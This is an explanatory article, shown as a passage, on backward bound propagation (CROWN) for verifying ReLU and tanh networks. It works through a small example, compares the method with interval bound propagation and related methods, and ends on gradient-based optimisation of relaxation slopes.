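# Backward bound propagation in neural network verification and its use in training robust classifiers and detectors

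## What is verified, and why does every neuron need a lower and an upper bound?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a trained network's output for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover it. Backward bound propagation, often called CROWN, is one of the main verification methods. For any neuron, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value that hold for every input in the set. Researchers use these bounds to check trained networks, and sometimes during training to produce networks that are easier to check. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank α,β-CROWN, a tool based on this method, first among the year's entrants, but they still call neural network verification an open problem.

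### The network, the perturbation set and the margin

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result, z, through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the ReLU outputs it unchanged and the neuron is "on"; if z is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the neuron is "off". In a classifier, the last layer has no activation function. It outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

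An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network misclassified 0.65% of the unaltered test images, but 99.57% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

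The perturbation set contains all inputs that an attacker may substitute for a given input x0. In most of the literature, these are the inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most a radius ε. For colour images, a typical ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step scale for each colour value. The same mathematics works for sets that don't involve an attacker. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system over a range of positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

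To state the question for a classifier, take the correct class y and a rival class k. The margin is the difference of their scores:

m(x) = score of y at x − score of k at x

If the margin m(x) stays positive over the whole perturbation set, class k can never win there. Verification therefore means finding the smallest value of m(x) over the perturbation set for each rival class and checking its sign. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) formulate the problem this way in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*.

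A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two neurons in its first layer:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- z3 = h1 + h2, a neuron in the second layer
- m = 2.5 − z3, the margin

### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

The ReLUs make verification hard. If we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a single linear function of the input, which is easy to minimise over a box. But different inputs switch on different neurons. In the example, each of the two neurons can be on or off, so there are four cases.

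| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | z3 equals | Largest value of z3 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 = 1, any x2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 | x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | throughout |

So z3 never exceeds 2, the margin never drops below 0.5, and the rival class cannot win.

Each further neuron of this kind doubles the number of cases. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2 to the power 300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Suppose we know pre-activation bounds l and u, so that z stays between them over the whole perturbation set. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on; if u is at most zero, it is always off. Such a neuron is called stable, and it needs no case distinction because it behaves linearly over the whole set. Only an unstable neuron, with l below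 zero and u above it, may be on or off. The first use of having both bounds on every neuron is therefore to identify which neurons require separate cases. Baharlouei and colleagues note that, in the worst case, N unstable neurons leave 2 to the power N subdomains to examine.

A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in general. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The inputs represent true-or-false variables, small groups of ReLUs compute whether at least one of three conditions holds, and the output reaches a target value exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies the entire formula. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula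 can be satisfied.

Restricting the shape of the network does not help much, because depth alone is enough to make verification hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking a property for every input is coNP-complete (the counterpart of NP-complete for questions about whether something always holds) even with only four neurons per layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks of that width with a single input between 0 and 1.

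Real networks do not have finely tuned weights, but exact verification can be hard even without them. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added random noise to every weight and bias and proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact method has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every starting network, even with one hidden layer. The theorems concern the worst case, and Soltanalian notes that they do not make typical trained networks hard to verify. In practice, Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

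### Sound and complete verifiers

Exact answers take a lot of computation, so verifiers differ in what they guarantee. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. Nobody wants to give up soundness, since an unsound certificate guarantees nothing, but completeness can be traded for less computation. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, notes that an incomplete verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, in which case the result is "don't know".

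The rules of the 2026 competition reflect the same priorities. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an undecided instance earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a 150-point penalty.

Complete verification leads to the case explosion described in the previous section. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs branch and bound (splitting the problem into cases and bounding each), which takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas an incomplete one can use a polynomial-time approximation. Tools often combine the two. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence. The tool first runs a PGD attack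 (projected gradient descent, a repeated gradient search for a harmful input inside the perturbation set), because one violating input is enough to disprove the property. If the attack fails, the tool computes bounds once over the whole set, and it starts splitting only if these are inconclusive. With a time limit, even splitting can end without a verdict.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get sound bounds is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It works forwards: it starts from the interval of each input coordinate and pushes an interval for each neuron through the network, one layer at a time. (IBP has a second career as a training method, and many networks owe their training to IBP bounds and only their final check to backward ones.)

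For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, it is convenient to describe the intervals by their centres μ and their radii r. The new centres and radii are

μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The bounds are then l = μ' − r' and u = μ' + r'. The reason for |W| is that in the worst case every incoming value moves in whichever direction pushes the neuron furthest, so the sign of a weight no longer matters, only its size. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output interval is simply [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal and colleagues put the total cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

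In the running example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Both first-layer neurons have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2] and are both unstable. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The second layer adds them, so z3 has centre 2 and radius 2 and lies in [0, 4]. The margin 2.5 − z3 is therefore at least −1.5.

The margin's true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds and the bound of −1.5 is sound. IBP still cannot prove the property, because that bound is negative.

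The bounds on h1 and h2 are exact, because each neuron takes every value from 0 to 2. The two-unit gap comes from adding their intervals. h1 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so a sum of 4 would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at once. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not record that h1 and h2 depend on the same x2.

This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which x lies in [0, 1] and interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The problem worsens when computations are chained, because each stage takes the previous stage's inflated interval as input. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) identifies deep networks as particularly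 affected for this reason.

For networks without activation functions the loss has an exact formula. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compared the smallest possible output box with the one from IBP. For two layers with weights W1 and W2, and every input radius equal to ε, the radii are:

- smallest possible box: |W2 W1| ε
- IBP: |W2| |W1| ε

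The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel, whereas the second takes absolute values first, which prevents cancellation. Without the ReLUs, the sum in the running example becomes z1 + z2 = 2·x1 because the x2 terms cancel. Its true radius is 2, but IBP gives 4. Mao and colleagues showed that for such linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius shrinks polynomially as the layers get wider and exponentially as the network gets deeper. They also give an example of a small ReLU network, on the same square of inputs as here, where the rival's score minus the correct score is at most −0.3. The network is therefore robust, but IBP can't prove it because its upper bound on that difference is 0.6.

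Some of the lost precision can be avoided, with no drawback, by subtracting the scores before bounding them. Suppose the correct class scores 2h and the rival scores h, with h in [0, 2]. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 0 − 2 = −2. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last layer with the margin calculation before they apply any intervals.

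To do the same throughout the network, we would have to write each neuron as an expression in the inputs, so that the x2 terms can cancel. This can be done exactly for linear layers, but not for the ReLUs between them, because they are nonlinear.

### Lines around a ReLU

The way out is to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, a pair called a linear relaxation. For a stable neuron both lines coincide with the function itself: the line z if it is always on, the line 0 if it is always off. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, Li and colleagues give the standard choice:

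α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph on the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). Backward bound propagation then substitutes such lines layer by layer, from a chosen neuron back to the input.

We need l and u before we can draw the upper line. No straight line stays above the ReLU for all values of z, because it would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above it far to the right and a slope of at most 0 to stay above it far to the left. An upper line is possible only on a finite interval, and its formula uses both endpoints.

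The tighter the interval, the closer the upper line is to the ReLU. At z = 0, the line's height above the ReLU is −l·u / (u − l). For z1 in the running example, with bounds [−2, 2], that height is 1. With bounds [−4, 4] it would be 2, and the area between the ReLU and the upper line, which is −l·u / 2, would grow from 2 to 8. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron appear unstable. Suppose a neuron's input z always stays between 0.5 and 3. The neuron is always on, and its exact relaxation is z itself. If we only know that z lies in [−1, 4], the upper line becomes 0.8·(z + 1), which gives 1.2 at z = 0.5, where the neuron's real output is 0.5.

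Bounds must be computed layer by layer, because the bounds on the first layer determine the lines around its ReLUs, these lines determine the bounds on the second layer, and so on up to the margin. Loose bounds on an early neuron widen the gap between its lines, which loosens the bounds on everything after it. A verifier can get its early bounds quickly from IBP. It can also solve a separate optimisation problem for each neuron; *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that this can account for the dependencies that intervals lose, but requires more computation. A third option is to run the backward method itself on every earlier neuron in turn.

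### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Papers on robust networks report three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched for perturbations that cause errors. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network's classification is correct over the entire perturbation set. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy.

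Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured all three for two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. They trained one on the worst inputs an attack could find (adversarial training), and the other with an added term from IBP bounds. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

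| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| With IBP bounds | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The true share of inputs on which a network is robust lies between the last two columns. The attack figure is an upper limit because an attack can miss harmful inputs, and the verifier figure is a lower limit because a verifier can fail to prove true properties. The limits are just over three percentage points apart for the second network, but for the first they are too far apart to narrow down the true share much. The "about 0%" means that the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that anyone found attacks on them.

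The gap between a network's certified accuracy and its higher accuracy under attack is sometimes due to real weakness in the network. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that the network still classified correctly after a 200-step PGD attack from ten random starting points, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

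Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues checked one of their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 in two ways. The verified error was 55.88% with IBP bounds alone and 49.98% with an exact solver, which was allowed ten minutes per image before falling back on a faster approximation. Nearly six points of the IBP figure therefore came from loose bounds.

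## How does a backward pass bound a single neuron?

Backward bound propagation starts at the neuron we want to bound and works towards the input. At each layer it keeps a linear function of that layer's values, whereas IBP keeps a pair of numbers for each neuron. For an upper bound, the function is at least the neuron's value everywhere in the perturbation set, and for a lower bound it is at most that value. The method computes a numerical bound only after it has written the function in terms of the input coordinates and combined the terms in each coordinate, some of which may cancel.

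A backward pass alternates between two kinds of substitution. At a linear layer, we replace each pre-activation value with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is exact. At a ReLU layer, we replace each output with a straight line in its pre-activation value, and the bound loses precision at this step.

### Why the sign of a coefficient decides the line

Suppose we want a lower bound, and the pass has reached an expression that contains the term a·h, where h = ReLU(z) is the output of an unstable neuron and a is a number. The linear relaxation offers two lines:

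α·z ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

If a is positive, multiplying by a preserves the inequalities, so a·α·z is at most a·h and we replace h with the lower line. If a is negative, multiplying by a reverses the inequalities, so a times the upper line is at most a·h and we replace h with the upper line. In both cases, the new term is no larger than the old one for any z between l and u, so the whole sum is no larger either and remains a lower bound. For an upper bound, we swap the two lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, proves the general theorem by repeating this argument once per layer.

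The argument relies on the two lines really enclosing the ReLU between l and u. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give a short proof:

- Lower line: if z is negative, α·z is at most 0, which is the ReLU's value. If z is positive, α·z is at most z, because α is at most 1.
- Upper line: if z is negative, the line is still at least 0, because z is at least l. If z is positive, we need z ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l). Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling the common term u·z leaves −l·z ≤ −l·u, which holds because −l is positive and z is at most u.

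### The running example, worked backwards

In the running example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line for each is 2·(z + 2) / 4, or 0.5·z + 1. Both coefficients in z3 = h1 + h2 are positive, so an upper bound on z3 needs the upper lines:

- z3 = h1 + h2
- ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)
- = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2
- = x1 + 2
- ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel. IBP gave 4 and the true maximum is 2, so the backward pass removes half of the error. For the margin m = 2.5 − h1 − h2, both coefficients are negative, so a lower bound uses the same upper lines. It gives m ≥ 0.5 − x1, which is at least −0.5. This is tighter than IBP's −1.5 but still negative, so it doesn't prove the property, even though the property is true.

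The remaining error comes entirely from the lines. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, for instance, z1 is 2, where the upper line meets the ReLU, and z2 is 0, where the line lies 1 above it. Along the edge x1 = 1, the gaps for the two neurons vary, but their sum is always 1.

A lower bound on z3 uses the lower lines. With the same slope α for both neurons, z3 is at least α·z1 + α·z2 = 2·α·x1, which has a minimum of −2·α. Slope 0 therefore gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact, and slope 1 gives −2. IBP already gave 0, so a backward bound with a badly chosen slope can be looser than the interval bound. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one. It can also search for a good α.

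If another ReLU follows z3, a bad slope also makes that stable ReLU count as unstable, because its input bounds are [−2, 3] instead of [0, 3].

Singh and colleagues explain their method on a network that begins with these same neurons and goes one layer deeper. It has another second-layer neuron, z4 = h1 − h2, followed by h3 = ReLU(z3), h4 = ReLU(z4) and an output o = h3 + h4 + 1. The two signs in z4 differ, so its upper bound takes the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2. With slope 0, this gives z4 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the mirror-image calculation gives z4 ≥ −2. Now z3 is stable, with bounds [0, 3], while z4 is unstable, and the output can be bounded from above:

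- o = h3 + h4 + 1
- ≤ z3 + (0.5·z4 + 1) + 1
- = (h1 + h2) + 0.5·(h1 − h2) + 2
- = 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2
- ≤ 1.5·(0.5·z1 + 1) + 0.5·(0.5·z2 + 1) + 2
- = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4
- ≤ 5.5

The true maximum is 5, and IBP gives 7. The fourth line shows why we collect terms before choosing upper or lower lines. h2 affects the output along two paths, with coefficient 1 through z3 and −0.5 through z4. The coefficients sum to 0.5, which is positive, so h2 gets its upper line. Relaxing the paths separately, with the upper line for the first and the lower line for the second, would have given a bound of 6.

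### From a linear function to a number

When the pass reaches the input, it has produced a linear function a·x + d, where a is a vector with one coefficient per input coordinate and d is a constant. As in IBP, the worst case over the usual perturbation set moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the function, so the minimum is a·x0 + d minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

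The same idea works for other perturbation sets. Many papers limit the p-norm of the change δ = x − x0, which is the p-th root of the sum of |δi| to the power p. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, states that a·δ can never exceed the p-norm of δ times the q-norm of a, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches this limit. The q-norm is called the dual norm of the p-norm. The bounds on the neuron are therefore

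l = a·x0 − ε·‖a‖q + d and u = a·x0 + ε·‖a‖q + d

where each formula uses the a and d from its own pass. Applied to the function x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 above, with x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the formula gives:

| What the attacker may do | p | q | Upper bound on o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every coordinate by up to 1 | ∞ | 1 | 5.5 |
| Move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 1 | 2 | 2 | about 5.12 |
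| Make changes that add up to at most 1 | 1 | ∞ | 5 |

In the last row, the attacker does best by changing only x1, which has the largest coefficient, by the full amount allowed. The lines are valid in all three cases because the square of inputs contains the other two sets. However, a verifier would normally recompute l and u for the smaller set and get tighter lines.

Researchers often use separate names for the two stages. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) calls the replacement of intermediate layers back-substitution and the evaluation over the perturbation set concretization. Concretization adds no error because it finds the exact extreme of the linear function. But the network's actual value at the input where that extreme occurs can be less extreme than the bound. For example, the bound of 3 on z3 occurs at x1 = 1, where z3 is actually 2. A negative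 bound on a margin therefore does not mean that the input is a counterexample.

### The algorithm in matrix form

Verifiers use matrices to bound all neurons of a layer together. Let vk be the vector of pre-activation values in layer k, and gk the vector of values after the ReLUs, with g0 = x. Then vk = Wk·g(k−1) + bk, where Wk and bk are the layer's weights and biases.

Suppose the pass has expressed the target neurons as at least A·gi + d, where A has one row per target neuron. Split A into A⁺, which keeps the positive entries and sets the rest to zero, and A⁻, which keeps the negative entries. For the ReLUs of layer i, collect the slopes of the lower lines in a diagonal matrix L, the slopes of the upper lines in a diagonal matrix U, and the constants of the upper lines in a vector t. The entries are:

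| Neuron | Slope in L | Slope in U | Constant in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | α | u / (u − l) | −u·l / (u − l) |

One step towards the input for a lower bound is then

- M = A⁺·L + A⁻·U
- new d = d + A⁻·t + M·bi
- new A = M·Wi

The upper-bound step swaps L and U, and adds A⁺·t instead of A⁻·t. Li and colleagues derive these formulas for a plain feedforward network and then generalise them to any computation that can be drawn as a graph without loops. A node in such a graph may feed several later nodes, so their algorithm adds up the coefficients from all of them before relaxing the node, as we did with h2.

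Written out for one neuron at a time, the complete procedure for a network with K layers is:

```
for k = 1 to K:                        # from the input to the output
  for each neuron j in layer k:        # neuron j acts as the output
    a = row j of Wk
    d = entry j of bk
    for i = k-1 down to 1:             # back towards the input
      for each neuron r in layer i:
        if l(r) >= 0:     slope = 1,          const = 0
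        else if u(r) <= 0: slope = 0,         const = 0
        else if a(r) < 0: slope = u/(u - l),  const = -u*l/(u - l)
        else:             slope = alpha,      const = 0
        d    = d + a(r) * const
        a(r) = a(r) * slope
      d = d + a * bi
      a = a * Wi
    l(j) = a*x0 - eps * dualnorm(a) + d
    # u(j): start again from row j, exchange the two
    # unstable cases, and add the norm term at the end
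```

To verify a classifier, we merge the margin calculation into the last layer, as in IBP, so the final lower bounds are bounds on the margins.

### Every hidden neuron takes a turn as the output

We need the outermost loop because the lines at each layer depend on that layer's l and u. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) uses the same procedure to compute all of these bounds. The first layer is a linear function of the input, so the closed formula gives its bounds without any relaxation. From the second layer on, we go layer by layer until we reach the margins, treating each neuron as if it were the network's output and running a backward pass from it.

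The number of passes grows quickly. In a network with ten layers, a pass from the margins alone crosses nine layers of ReLUs. If we also start from each of the nine hidden layers, the crossings add up to 45. If every hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, we must bound 9,000 neurons from above and below before we can bound the first margin. *ConstraintFlow* (2024), which presents a programming language for writing such analyses, identifies back-substitution as the most computationally demanding step.

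Singh and colleagues point out that a verifier can reduce its work by running the full substitution for selected neurons only, or by stopping early and inserting the intervals it already has for that layer. In the running example, stopping at h1 + h2 and inserting [0, 2] for each term gives an upper bound of 4, the same as IBP. In that sense, IBP is a backward pass that stops after one step instead of continuing to the input.

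We cannot solve directly for the largest ε that a network can provably withstand around a given input. The formula for the last step is linear in ε, but l and u also depend on ε, and they determine the slopes and constants at every layer. Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore use a binary search. They run the whole recursion for a trial ε, raise ε if the bound on the margin is positive, lower it otherwise, and repeat until the value is precise enough.

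### How the pass differs from gradient backpropagation

The method closely resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients during training. Both start at the end of the network, move back one layer at a time and multiply by the same weight matrices. But backpropagation describes the network near a single input, multiplying by 1 at each ReLU that is on for that input and by 0 at each one that is off. In the running example, the gradient of z3 with respect to (x1, x2) is (2, 0) at the input (0.5, 0), where both neurons are on, and (0, 0) at (−0.5, 0), where both are off. A backward bound pass instead produces one function, x1 + 2, that lies above z3 at every input in the square.

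The backward pass multiplies each coefficient by the slope of a line that bounds the activation function. This slope can be a fraction, and the sign of the coefficient determines which line the pass uses. The pass also keeps track of constants, which play no part in a gradient. If there are no unstable neurons, the network is linear over the perturbation set, all the lines are exact, and the coefficients that the pass returns equal the gradient.

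Another difference, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), is that backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, which tends to be small, whereas back-substitution starts from all layers, including convolutional ones that can have orders of magnitude more neurons. This explains why two sources seem to disagree about how much computation is needed. That paper describes back-substitution as needing more computation and memory than backpropagation, while Li and colleagues describe the running time of a backward bound pass as comparable to that of an ordinary gradient pass. Their comparison is for one pass, with all the lines already available.

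Training uses gradients to change the weights, while a bound pass keeps them fixed. But the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, except at isolated kinks, so a training procedure can backpropagate through the entire bound calculation and adjust the weights to improve the bounds.

### Enclosing tanh and other functions

Nothing in the sign rule is specific to ReLUs. Any activation function will do if we can find a line below it and a line above it between l and u. Zhang and colleagues work this out for tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and for two functions of similar shape, the sigmoid and the arctangent. All three curve upwards to the left of zero and flatten out to the right of it, which leads to three cases:

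- If l and u are both positive, the curve bends downwards throughout. The straight line through its two endpoints lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If both are negative, the curve bends upwards. The line through the endpoints is now the upper line, and any tangent serves as the lower line.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point to the right of zero. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of zero. A binary search finds the points of contact.

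If the tangent in the last case would touch the curve outside the interval, the line through the two endpoints replaces it.

When l and u have opposite signs, Singh and colleagues use a simpler construction. Both lines have the same slope, which is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The lower line passes through the curve's left endpoint and the upper line through its right endpoint. Since tanh is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, the curve is at least as steep as the lines everywhere in the interval. The curve and the lower line meet at the left endpoint, so the curve never drops below the line.

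The simpler lines avoid the search but can be much looser. For tanh with inputs z between −1 and 1, the upper line from Singh and colleagues is about 0.42·z + 0.34, and the area between it and the curve is 0.68. The tangent line from Zhang and colleagues is about 0.82·z + 0.05, which reduces that area to 0.11.

Functions of two variables, such as the product p·q, can have linear bounds too. If p ≥ lp and q ≥ lq, then (p − lp)·(q − lq) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives the linear lower bound p·q ≥ lq·p + lp·q − lp·lq. Li and colleagues list such products, division, sine and softmax among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports, so the tool is not limited to plain ReLU networks.

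### Where the method came from

Four papers from 2018 and early 2019 derived nearly the same procedure in different ways. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) wanted bounds that could be computed quickly enough to use in training. They replaced every unstable ReLU with the triangle between its upper line and the two lower lines 0 and z. Finding the smallest margin under these conditions is a linear program, in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear. Solving one for each image and each rival class would have taken too long.

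Their solution uses duality. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual program that maximises something else, and any permitted solution of the dual, however poor, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that permitted dual solutions can be computed by a network that is almost identical to the backpropagation network. It uses the transposed weight matrices, and at an unstable neuron it transforms the incoming value ν̂ into

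ν = u / (u − l) · [ν̂]⁺ − α·[ν̂]⁻

where [ν̂]⁺ and [ν̂]⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts. This is the sign rule in another notation. The dual value is the coefficient from the backward pass with its sign reversed, so a positive ν̂ corresponds to a negative coefficient and receives the slope of the upper line. The dual objective also contains the term −ε·‖ν̂‖1, evaluated at the input, which is the closed-form last step. Any α between 0 and 1 is permitted. Wong and Kolter fixed it at u / (u − l), the slope of the upper line.

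Weng and colleagues' algorithm, Fast-Lin, replaces each unstable ReLU with two parallel lines of slope u / (u − l) and computes the bounds directly, without a linear program. They noted that the calculation is the same as Wong and Kolter's, although the reasoning behind it is different. Parallel lines are practical because the upper and lower functions then differ only in their constants. In the running example, Fast-Lin gives x1 ≤ z3 ≤ x1 + 2.

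CROWN dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel, and extended the method to general activation functions. (Zhang and colleagues also describe a version with quadratic curves instead of lines.) For ReLUs, they choose the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the function. With slope α, that area is

(1 − α)·u² / 2 + α·l² / 2

This area changes linearly with α, so it is always smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. The rule is to use slope 1 if u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise. For a neuron with bounds [−1, 3], the area is 0.5 with slope 1, 1.5 with the parallel line and 4.5 with slope 0.

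Zhang and colleagues compared the largest ε that each method could certify, averaged over 100 images with a randomly chosen rival class for each. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, a gain of 21%. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, it rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%. Both gains come from the choice of slope for the lower line, since the two methods use the same upper line.

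Singh and colleagues developed DeepPoly from abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by tracking a set that contains all possible values of each variable. DeepPoly stores four things for each variable: a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound, a constant lower bound and a constant upper bound. Keeping both lower lines, 0 and z, would be more precise, but the number of lower bounds would grow exponentially. In the running example, z3 would already have four, and a sum with p positive coefficients would have 2^p. DeepPoly therefore keeps the line that gives the smaller area, as CROWN does. Its other contributions include support for max-pooling layers (which output the largest of several values), protection against rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and proofs that cover rotations of an image.

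The running example happens to be a tie for the area rule. Because u equals −l, every slope leaves the same area, and the two papers break the tie in opposite ways:

| Method | Lower slope of an unstable ReLU | Slope for bounds [−2, 2] | Resulting bounds on z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual network, Fast-Lin | u / (u − l) | 0.5 | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | 1 | [−2, 3] |
| DeepPoly | 0 if u ≤ −l, otherwise 1 | 0 | [0, 3] |

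CROWN has the loosest lower bound here, even though its rule did better than Fast-Lin's on the larger networks. The rule is a heuristic because the area measures only how well a line fits one neuron, not how the rest of the network uses that neuron.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that these methods are all greedy ways of solving the same relaxed problem, in which every activation function is replaced by bounds above and below it. They are greedy because the pass settles on a single lower line for each neuron as it goes, whereas an exact solver for the linear program could use the lines 0 and z together. CROWN, Fast-Lin and DeepPoly approach the problem directly by substituting lines, while Wong and Kolter approach it through the dual. Methods that use the same lines give the same results, and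 changing α turns one method into another.

How much this loosens the bound depends on the network. Weng and colleagues tested MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, which were small enough to solve exactly. On their two-layer network, Fast-Lin certified an average ε of 0.0309, and solving the linear programs exactly raised that to only 0.0319. The true average, computed with Reluplex, was 0.0777. Most of the shortfall on this network came from replacing the ReLUs with straight-sided regions, and little came from the greedy shortcut.

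The margin in the running example is an extreme case of this. Its lower bound uses only the upper lines, which are the same in all four papers, so all of these methods give −0.5. Neither changing α nor solving the linear program exactly would change this bound.

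## How can the bounds be made tighter?

A backward bound can be loose because the slopes α are badly chosen, which is easy to correct. It can also be loose because straight lines around single neurons can't describe how the neurons behave together. The margin in the running example has the second problem. Its bound is −0.5 for any choice of slopes, while its true minimum is 0.5. To close that gap, a verifier has to relax several neurons jointly, split the problem into cases or add constraints.

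### Choosing the slopes by gradient ascent

Take the function f = ReLU(z) − z/2 with z = x1 + x2 and both inputs between −1 and 1, so that z lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so a lower bound uses the lower line α·z:

- f ≥ α·z − 0.5·z
- = (α − 0.5)·z
- ≥ −2·|α − 0.5|

Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1, so CROWN and DeepPoly get the same loose result here. Slope 0.5 gives 0, which is exact because f equals |z|/2. If the second term were −0.3·z instead, the best slope would be 0.3, with the same l and u. A rule based only on l and u therefore cannot always find the best slope.

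Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, optimise the slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. The verifier computes the bound and its gradient with respect to every slope, then moves each slope in the direction that raises the bound. It resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1, then repeats the process. In the example, the gradient at α = 1 is −2, so one step of size 0.25 moves α to 0.5. Every slope in the range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any iteration.

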